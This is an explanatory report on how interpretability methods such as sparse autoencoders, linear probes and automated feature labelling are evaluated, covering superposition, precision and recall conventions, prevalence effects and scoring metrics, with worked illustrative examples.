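# Evaluating interpretability from concept to feature and from feature to concept

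## Background: units, concepts and labels inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Today it focuses mainly on large language models (the systems behind chat assistants) and networks that classify images. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, without recording what any of them represents. Some researchers start with a part of the trained network and try to work out what it represents. Others start with a concept people care about, such as deception or a particular language, and look for the part that represents it. Both approaches produce claims that can be wrong, and evaluating interpretability means testing those claims.

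### Activations, neurons and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed afterward. A list of d activations is also a point in a space of d dimensions, so a researcher can study directions in that space as well as single numbers in the list.

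A neuron is one number in the list, at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that applying the function separately distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in the space, and makes training somewhat more likely to align meaning with them. In the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation favours one axis over another, so meaning could lie along any direction.

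Researchers hope to find concepts along an axis or a direction. A concept is a property of inputs or outputs that people can recognise and mark as present or absent, such as the colour red or legal language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly for any reusable piece of information in a network, including pieces that no human phrase describes. Most research deals with concepts people can recognise, and evaluation more or less has to, because nobody can check a unit against a property they cannot recognise.

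Some neurons come close to the simplest arrangement, in which each concept has its own neuron, but many respond to several concepts. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm in large language models.

Elhage and colleagues offered an explanation they called superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are nearly at right angles. They trained very small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When all the properties occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap,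 the presence of one property looks like a faint presence of others, and the network has to filter out this interference. There is less interference when properties are rare, because they seldom occur together.

A made-up case with smaller numbers shows the effect on neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs may be negative, and represents three concepts along three directions spread evenly around a circle:

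- DNA sequences: (0.87, 0.5)
- legal language: (−0.87, 0.5)
- Hebrew text: (0, −1)

The second neuron outputs 0.5 for both a DNA sequence and a statute. Anyone who looked at that neuron alone would find it polysemantic, although the layer as a whole clearly distinguishes the two concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need, so their existence does not prove superposition. Researchers also still study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. This report therefore uses the word "unit" for both neurons and the alternatives to them. A unit is any part of a network, or of a tool that researchers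 train on the network, that gives one number per input. A direction is also a unit, and its number is the extent to which the activations point along it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions and nobody knows which, one remedy is to learn the directions from the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the activations x at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each x as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. The list is the dictionary, and researchers choose its size, m, to be larger than the number of dimensions in x. Each entry is a feature. (Some papers call it a latent, and many use "feature" loosely for anything a network represents.)

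The encoder comes first. For each feature i it computes one number:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The number bᵢ shifts the total up or down, and an operation called ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero by taking the maximum of the total and zero. The m resulting numbers form the sparse code, called "sparse" because nearly all of them should be zero for any one token.

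The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant. The gap between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to keep down a total of two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty proportional to the sum of the code:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

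*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes what each part is for. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input well but not separate anything in it. A large λ makes the code very sparse, but the reconstruction loses information.

Suppose an autoencoder has been trained perfectly on the same two-neuron layer. It has three features, one for each concept. Each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction both equal its concept's direction, and all the constants are zero.

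| Input | Activations x | DNA feature | Legal feature | Hebrew feature | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.87, 0.5) |
| English statute | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−0.87, 0.5) |
| Hebrew poem | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, −1) |
| Hebrew contract | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.43, −0.25) |

The second neuron's activation did not distinguish the DNA sequence from the statute, but each now has its own feature. In the last row, two concepts occur together. Their directions partly cancel, so the encoder activates both features at half strength and the reconstruction falls short of the input. An input with all three concepts would be reconstructed even less accurately, because the three directions add up to (0, 0), the same as for an input with none of them.

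Real dictionaries are much larger. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent that no feature describes. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

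Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in sparsity or dictionary size can produce very different ones. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when training is repeated from a different random starting point, with the frequent and clear ones the most stable. A feature therefore depends on both the model and the particular autoencoder, so a feature reported as "the" feature for something may not appear in another autoencoder trained on the same model.

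Training also doesn't name the features. The columns in the table above have headings only because the example began with known concepts. A real autoencoder's features are only numbered, for example from 1 to 34 million. A researcher or another language model has to look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and write a short description, called a label, such as "legal language". Many papers call the label an explanation, which can be misleading because it may be only a guess from a handful of examples.

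### Linear probes

A linear probe works from the other end. The researcher picks a concept beforehand, collects inputs that contain it and inputs that do not, marks each one accordingly, and records the model's activations on all of them. Training then finds weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · x + b

comes out high for the inputs with the concept and low for the rest. For legal language in the two-neuron layer, a probe could arrive at the weights (−0.87, 0.5), the very direction of the legal feature.

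A probe uses the same arithmetic as one line of the encoder up to the final step, so it is a unit like any other. Training an autoencoder selects directions that help rebuild the activations, whatever those directions mean, while a probe's direction is learned from examples that people have marked. Rocchi and colleagues make much the same comparison between autoencoders and concept bottleneck models, which engineers train to compute their outputs from a list of human-chosen concepts. These models also learn a set of directions but differ from autoencoders in how they select it.

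A probe therefore needs no label afterwards, because researchers choose its concept before training it. But it needs examples for every new concept, and it cannot find one that nobody thought to look for. A good score means that the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use it, or that the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the concept. One safeguard they describe is a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on examples marked at random. If that probe does nearly as well, the first one's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

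### When a unit fires

Units give numbers, and concepts are present or absent. To compare the two, somebody has to decide how large a number counts as firing.

For a sparse autoencoder, the obvious rule is that a feature is active whenever its value is above zero, which is how Templeton and colleagues use the word "active". Because of interference, this rule also counts weak values on unrelated text. Suppose an English recipe, unrelated to any of the three concepts, leaves the two-neuron layer at (0.10, −0.05). The DNA feature then has a value of about 0.06 and the Hebrew feature 0.05, so both fire on the recipe. With a threshold of 0.2, neither would fire on the recipe, but the Hebrew feature would still fire on the Hebrew contract, where its value was 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, it would not fire on the contract either. Whether the label "Hebrew text" is accurate therefore depends partly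 on the threshold. Raising it can reduce false alarms, which lower precision, but can also add missed cases, which lower recall.

Some autoencoders have such a rule built in. Barez and colleagues describe two common designs. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature during training and sets everything at or below it to zero. A Top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest values for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150, so a feature can be set to zero just because enough others were stronger on that token. Probes and neurons also need a cut-off. A natural way to choose one for a probe is to use the marked examples, which already show how often each choice would be wrong.

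### Two questions about representation

A researcher can start with a unit and ask what it represents, in which case the answer is a label. A researcher can also start with a concept and ask where it is represented. The answer may then be one unit, several units, or the finding that no unit tracks the concept well.

The two questions would be equivalent if every concept had exactly one unit and every unit exactly one concept, but the two-neuron layer doesn't meet that condition. Its second neuron represents DNA or legal language, with a negative reading for Hebrew, while the direction for legal language runs across both neurons. Autoencoder features can also fail to meet the condition. A feature that fires only on Hebrew contracts may have an accurate label and still be a poor place to look for legal language in general. Larger dictionaries sometimes split a concept among several narrow features,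 or leave a general feature silent where a specific one fires instead.

Researchers already treat the two directions as separate tasks. Reverse engineering decomposes a network into parts, describes what each part does, and then tests the descriptions. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept and searches for the parts that represent it. Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for open-ended exploration of what a model contains, and probes or other supervised methods when the researcher can name the concept in advance.

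The difference matters to an auditor, someone who examines a model for harmful behaviour or dangerous knowledge. An auditor often starts with a concept and needs to know whether any unit will reveal it. Every label in a catalogue of units could be correct, and an auditor using it could still miss the hazard.

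## The two directions defined, and how precision and recall depend on them

A small table of made-up scores shows how accurate labels can hide a hazard. Suppose a researcher knows, for each text snippet in a collection, which of three units fire on it and which of three concepts it contains. For each unit-concept pair, the researcher computes a match score called F1. This is twice the number of snippets where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where the unit fires plus the number where the concept is present. F1 is 1 when the unit fires on exactly the snippets that contain the concept, and 0 when it fires on none of them.

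| Unit | Weapon instructions | Chemistry | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| u2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| u3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Feature-first evaluation gives a unit a label and tests whether the label describes when the unit fires. Here, each unit's label is the concept with the highest score in its row, so u1 and u2 both get "chemistry" and u3 gets "cooking". Each label is the best of the three available for its unit, but searching the labels for weapon instructions will find nothing.

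Concept-first evaluation takes a concept, searches for the unit or units that represent it, and tests how well they track it. Here that means reading down a column. The best unit for weapon instructions is u2, which was labelled "chemistry" when reading by row. Its score of 0.40 is weak, but the researcher now knows which unit to look at and how far to trust it. Reading by column also has a gap, because u1 is not the best unit for any concept and so remains undescribed.

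In symbols, if s(k, t) is the score of unit k on concept t, the two procedures are:

- feature-first: for each k, find the t that makes s(k, t) largest
- concept-first: for each t, find the k that makes s(k, t) largest

Both procedures could use the same nine numbers, but researchers seldom compute the whole table. Those who start from units usually write a free-form label for each one and score only that label, so there is one score per row and no fixed set of columns. Starting from a concept requires the full column for that concept, because any unit might be the best.

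Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, computed such columns for autoencoders trained on two image models. One of their test sets contains bird photographs that people had labeled with attributes such as belly pattern. The study counted a feature as firing whenever its value was above zero and, in the simplest version of the method, matched each attribute to the feature with the highest F1. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also reports the F1 of the best autoencoder unit for each concept, in both images and text.

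The best score in a column tends to rise with the number of rows, even if the units are meaningless. Suppose 10 of 100 snippets contain a concept, and each unit fires on 10 snippets at random. On average, a unit fires on one snippet that contains the concept, for an F1 of 0.10. The best of ten such units will usually score 0.20 or 0.30, and the best of a thousand is almost certain to reach 0.40, which is as good as u2's match with weapon instructions. Klotz and colleagues found that matching scores rose with dictionary size even in untrained autoencoders with random weights, so they subtract an untrained autoencoder's score when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The best score in a row also tends to rise with the number of candidate labels, because each label gives the unit another chance to match by luck. Testing on more snippets reduces the effect in both cases.

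A column may also contain no good score. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, distinguishes this problem from the quality of labels. Anthropic had measured how often the concept is present when a feature fires, while the critique is about how likely an important concept is to get a feature. As a rough check, its author took 22 safety-relevant features from Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million features, looked for related ones in the dictionary of 34 million, and found them for only 7. This is one person's count from a short list, but checking labels would not have revealed the missing features.

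### Precision and recall

F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of a unit's firings in which the concept is present:

precision = P(concept | unit fires)

Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the unit fires:

recall = P(unit fires | concept)

The bar means "given that". Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of snippets where the unit fires and the concept occurs. Precision divides it by the number of snippets where the unit fires, and recall by the number where the concept occurs.

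The scores for u2 could have come from a test set in which it fires on 100 snippets, some of which contain more than one concept:

| Concept | Snippets with the concept | Of these, u2 fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cooking | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this version, u2 fires on every weapon instruction, with three false alarms for each one. A unit that fired on a quarter of the weapon instructions and on nothing else would also have an F1 of 0.40, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. An auditor could use u2 to select snippets for a closer look. The other unit would miss three out of four weapon instructions, so its failure to fire would be weak evidence that a snippet is harmless.

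Every cell of the score table has both a precision and a recall, whichever direction the researcher started from. A researcher who starts from a unit already has its firings, which are enough to estimate precision. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies. They write that perhaps the most common method is to show people some inputs on which a unit is highly active and ask whether the label fits. This measures precision among the strongest firings but does not measure recall. To measure recall, a researcher needs occurrences of the concept, including those on which the unit does not fire, and a researcher who starts from a concept has to collect these anyway. Templeton and colleagues, who started from features, measured precision for several of them but found recall harder to quantify, partly because it is hard to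 produce text about a concept without bias.

The direction also affects what a researcher does about a poor result. Suppose u2 fires on 70 per cent of chemistry snippets, and the ones it misses are all about food chemistry. A researcher who started from the unit can narrow its label to "chemistry, except food chemistry", which raises recall to 100 per cent without changing the unit. A researcher who started from chemistry cannot redefine the concept to suit the unit, and has to find another unit that fires on the food chemistry snippets or report that u2 misses them.

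### Why the names change places

Papers differ on which of the two quantities they call precision and which they call recall. The definitions above treat a unit as a detector of a concept, so the unit's firing is the prediction and the concept's presence is the ground truth. Precision is then the share of the unit's firings where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the unit fires. Klotz and colleagues use the terms this way.

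One can also use the label to predict the unit's firing, by predicting that the unit fires on every snippet that fits the label. The unit's actual firing is then the ground truth. The label "weapon instructions" fits 25 snippets, and u2 fires on all of them, so the label has a precision of 1. But u2 fires on 100 snippets in total, so the label has a recall of only 0.25. The counts are the same as before, but the values of precision and recall are swapped.

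Oikarinen and colleagues adopt this second framing, which they call simulation. They say that the choice is arbitrary and that a 2015 study used "precision" for what they call recall. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on automated labelling, also treats the explanation as a classifier, so high recall means that the explanation identifies most of the text that activates the feature.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the words in the same way when they warn that overly broad explanations have "good recall but poor precision". In their example, a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but its explanation covers every use of "stop". The word "stop" is present whenever the unit fires, but most uses of "stop" don't make it fire. With the unit as the detector, it has good precision but poor recall, so a reader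 who missed the change of framing would read the warning backwards.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses a different pair of terms, specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the likelihood that a concept is present when the detector fires, and sensitivity is the likelihood that the detector fires when the concept is present. Sensitivity means the same in medicine, but a medical test's specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. For a unit, that would be the share of snippets without the concept on which it doesn't fire.

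| Quantity | Unit as detector (Klotz and colleagues) | Label as predictor (Oikarinen and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) | Anthropic | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings in which the concept is present | precision | recall | specificity | positive predictive value |
| Share of the concept's occurrences in which the unit fires | recall | precision | sensitivity | sensitivity |
| Share of snippets without the concept on which the unit stays silent | true negative rate | – | – | specificity |

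Some differences between studies remain after their terms are translated, because recall also depends on how each study describes the concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that earlier work tested sensitivity against an intermediate description, such as a written label, a word pattern or a list of concepts. A low figure can therefore result from a description that is too broad, even if the unit fires reliably.

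### How prevalence changes precision

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test material, and the effect can be very large for rare concepts. Suppose that 1,000 snippets in a collection of 1,000,000 contain a concept, and that a unit fires on 900 of them and on 1 per cent of the other 999,000. The unit then produces 9,990 false alarms. Now suppose that a researcher tests the same unit on a balanced set, with 1,000 snippets that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't.

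| | Natural text | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with the concept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Snippets without it | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct firings | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Nearly every firing is correct on the balanced set, but about eleven in twelve are false alarms in natural text. The unit's specificity in the medical sense is 99 per cent in both, so someone who mistook that figure for specificity in Anthropic's sense would overestimate the unit's precision on natural text twelvefold.

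If r is recall, f is the share of snippets without the concept on which the unit fires, and p is the concept's prevalence, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With the formula, a researcher can measure r and f on a balanced set and calculate the precision to expect in other datasets. When a concept is rare, even moderate precision requires a very low false-alarm rate. To reach 50 per cent precision in the million snippets, the unit would have to fire on no more than 0.09 per cent of the snippets without the concept, about an eleventh of its present rate. A balanced set of 2,000 snippets is too small to measure that rate reliably, because it would produce only about one false alarm on average.

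*Towards Monosemanticity* describes a unit that good, a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired. Those figures imply that the feature was more than 3,000 times as likely to fire on a token of Arabic script as on any other token, compared with a ratio of 90 for the unit in the table. The feature's precision rose from 25 per cent when it was barely active to 98 per cent at high activations. Arabic script is an unusually easy case, however, because a program can recognise it from the characters alone.

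Prevalence can also change which unit has the highest F1 for a concept. Suppose a second unit fires on only 500 of the 1,000 snippets with the concept, but on just 0.01 per cent of snippets without it. On the balanced set its F1 is 0.67, well below the first unit's 0.94. On natural text it produces only about 100 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.63, compared with 0.15 for the first unit. A researcher who used the balanced set to choose a unit for natural text would therefore choose the one with the lower F1 there.

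Recall stays the same when a researcher adds or removes snippets that don't contain the concept, so using a balanced set doesn't distort it. But recall depends on which examples of the concept are in the set. If all the weapon instructions come from one textbook, the recall measured on them may not hold for instructions in a chat or a novel. Anthropic's 2024 update therefore recommends examples that represent how the concept is likely to appear. For that update, a language model picked the examples out of a large body of text.

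### Scores that combine precision and recall

With precision P and recall R, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two than the ordinary average is. For u2 and weapon instructions, the ordinary average of 0.25 and 1 is 0.63, but F1 is 0.40.

Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of snippets where the unit fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. For u2 and weapon instructions it is 25/100, or 0.25. The two scores always put pairings in the same order, because one can calculate either from the other:

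F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

Neither formula counts the snippets where the unit does not fire and the concept is absent. In the million-snippet example there are 989,010 of these, so a score that counts them will mostly reflect them. Accuracy, the share of all snippets where the unit fires if and only if the concept is present, is 99.0 per cent for the unit that fires on 900 of the 1,000 occurrences, but would be 99.9 per cent for a unit that never fired.

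F1 and IoU both require a threshold for firing. The area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, avoids choosing one. A researcher ranks the snippets by the unit's value, lowers the threshold one snippet at a time, and records precision and recall at each step. The area is the sum of the precisions, each multiplied by the increase in recall at that step. Suppose four snippets have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first and third contain the concept:

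| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Added to the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |

The AUPRC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the concept's prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is poor for a concept that appears in a quarter of the snippets but very good for one that appears in one snippet in a thousand.

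The better-known ROC curve plots recall against the share of snippets without the concept on which the unit fires. The area under it does not depend on prevalence. If the unit in the million-snippet example gives only a yes or no, its area is 0.945 both on natural text, where most of its firings are false alarms, and on the balanced set, where nearly all are correct. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed that ROC plots can mislead readers in this way when the cases of interest are rare, because readers misinterpret specificity, in the medical sense of the share of negative cases correctly classified as negative.

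### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scores can distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. They begin with a unit that fires on pets. It fires on the first three of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table below gives precision and recall with the unit as the detector, so those two headings are swapped compared with the paper.

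| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect precision, because every image on which the unit fires shows a pet, and therefore an animal. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect recall, because the unit fires on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU and F1 score.

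The researchers turned this example into two tests that can be run without knowing what the labels mean. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of a concept's correct marks, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests.

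They ran the tests on neurons and linear probes from image and language models, in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. Of the 18 scores they tried, 5 passed: F1, IoU, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. The last two compare the unit's full range of values with the marks. These are some of the results for the real units, again with precision and recall translated:

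| Score | Fell when marks were missing | Fell when there were extra marks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |

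The zero for precision is inevitable because adding marks can never lower the share of firings that carry a mark. The broadest label therefore always does at least as well as the right one. When marks are deleted at random, recall stays the same on average but moves up or down by chance for each unit, so it falls for about half of them.

Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in one input out of 1,000 and a unit fires on exactly those inputs. The extra-labels test adds one wrong mark per 1,000 inputs, which lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.999, a change too small to notice. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, and both would drop just as far if the concept occurred in one input out of a million. Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve also fell sharply when the concept was present in about half the inputs, and failed only as the concept became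 rarer. This makes them a poor choice for sparse autoencoder features, which are trained to fire rarely.

A good score can also fail because of how researchers sample inputs. Pearson correlation passed on random inputs but failed when half of them came from the inputs that activated the unit most. OpenAI used this sampling scheme in early work on automatic labels, and Anthropic used it with a related score. The test used 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a label is wrong about one input in 1,000, 25 random inputs will rarely include one of its errors, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs where the unit fires and behaves much like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that labels with very high scores under this scheme had fairly low F1. They add that researchers can keep the extra active inputs if they correct for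 the oversampling.

Random marks may not imitate real mistakes well, since people who label a pet neuron "animal" are not adding images at random. The researchers therefore ran two more tests with image categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced each concept with the next broader category in one test and with its largest subcategory in the other. The same five scores still fell for more than 90 per cent of units.

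These tests hold the unit fixed and vary the label, as in a feature-first evaluation, but the choice of score matters just as much in a concept-first search. In a search for weapon instructions, a unit that fires only once, on a single weapon instruction, would rank first by precision alone, and a unit that fires on everything would rank first by recall alone. F1, IoU, correlation and cosine similarity stay the same when unit and concept are swapped, so what the tests show about labels that are too broad or too narrow also applies to units that fire too often or too seldom. AUPRC isn't symmetrical. The version that passed varies a threshold on how strongly the label applies to each input. The reverse version, which varies a threshold on the unit's value as in the four-snippet example, failed only on simulated concepts present in about half the inputs, so the problem would not arise in a search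 for a rare hazard.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement, and the five scores performed differently in a further comparison. The researchers took units whose concepts they already knew, mostly the output neurons of classifiers, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept. They then measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Recall alone reached 0.80 and precision alone 0.67. The researchers think correlation and cosine similarity did better than F1 because reducing a unit's values to firing or not firing loses information and no single threshold rule suits every unit. They also caution that units inside a network may behave differently from output neurons.

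Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons doesn't change how their activations differ between inputs, but it reduced cosine similarity's performance in this comparison almost to zero. This is because a high average activation makes a neuron look like a match for any concept that is nearly always present. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting the averages, so the added constant had no effect on it.

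## Starting from units: how labels are written and scored

F1, IoU and correlation all compare when a unit fires with when a concept is present. A researcher who starts from a unit knows only when it fires, so someone has to write a label and then decide which texts it fits. Language models now usually do both, and the scores depend heavily on which texts the models are given.

### Labels from a fixed list

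In an early version of the procedure, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) chose labels for the units of image classifiers from a fixed list instead of writing them. They assembled images annotated, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. Each unit gives one number per location in an image, and they counted a unit as firing where its value was in the top 0.5 per cent across all the images. They then computed the IoU between those locations and each concept's annotations, and labelled the unit with the best match if its IoU was above 0.04.

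The firing rule partly explains why that cut-off looks so low. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the image area and a unit fires on 0.5 per cent, all of it inside the concept, the IoU is only 0.05. The unit has perfect precision but a recall of 5 per cent.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people the 15 image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether the label described most of them. In the last of five layers, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because the list had too few colours and textures to describe what those units detect. Even a unit with a clear meaning can't get a good label if its concept is missing from the list, a restriction that free-form labels remove.

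### Writing a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for the roughly 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. EleutherAI later built Delphi, a pipeline that does the same for autoencoder features. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two systems dominate current practice.

Delphi starts by collecting activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent of the features never fired on this sample, compared with only 1 per cent on text closer to the model's training data. A feature for a rare hazard could therefore end up without a label because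 the sample contained no example of the hazard.

For each remaining feature, the pipeline selects 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, marks the tokens responsible and lists how strongly each one activated it. A language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. One feature fired in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

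The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest firings, the labels were short and specific but often failed to cover weaker firings. Sampling evenly across ten levels of strength produced labels that covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to mean much. A score based only on the strongest firings would not reveal that a label fails to cover weaker ones, because the label would be tested on the same kind of passage it was written from.

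### Scoring a label

The common test described earlier, in which people judge a label against a unit's strongest firings, estimates

P(label fits | unit fires strongly)

which is precision at the top of the unit's range.

Templeton and colleagues extended the test to weaker firings and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a scale. They had Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's label with the text at about 1,000 of its firings and give each one a grade:

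- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is related to the passage but not to the part near the highlighted text, or only vaguely related
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text

They then plotted the grades against the strength of the firing. For four features chosen for their straightforward meanings, the strongest firings all matched the labels well, while weaker firings matched less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers were not too concerned about the weaker matches, because the strongest firings affect the model's behaviour most.

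The rubric still measures only precision, because all the graded texts activate the feature. As a basic check of recall, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on that sentence. A famous landmark is an easy case, though, because it is obvious which texts are about it.

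Simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, uses texts on which the unit is silent as well. A language model reads the label and predicts the unit's activation on every token of a set of passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, with all the passages pooled:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on "retreat" in "They were forced to retreat again" and 0 on the other five words. A simulator that predicts 10 for "retreat" and 0 elsewhere gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it also predicts 10 for "forced", the score drops to 0.63.

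The standard sample has five passages from the unit's strongest firings and five random ones, so the score behaves much like precision, for the reason given in the last section. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out another difficulty: a high score may be due to the simulator's own pattern-matching rather than the quality of the label.

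Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tasks that require much less compute. In detection, a language model receives the label and a passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it receives the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. The unit fires on the marked tokens in only some of the passages.

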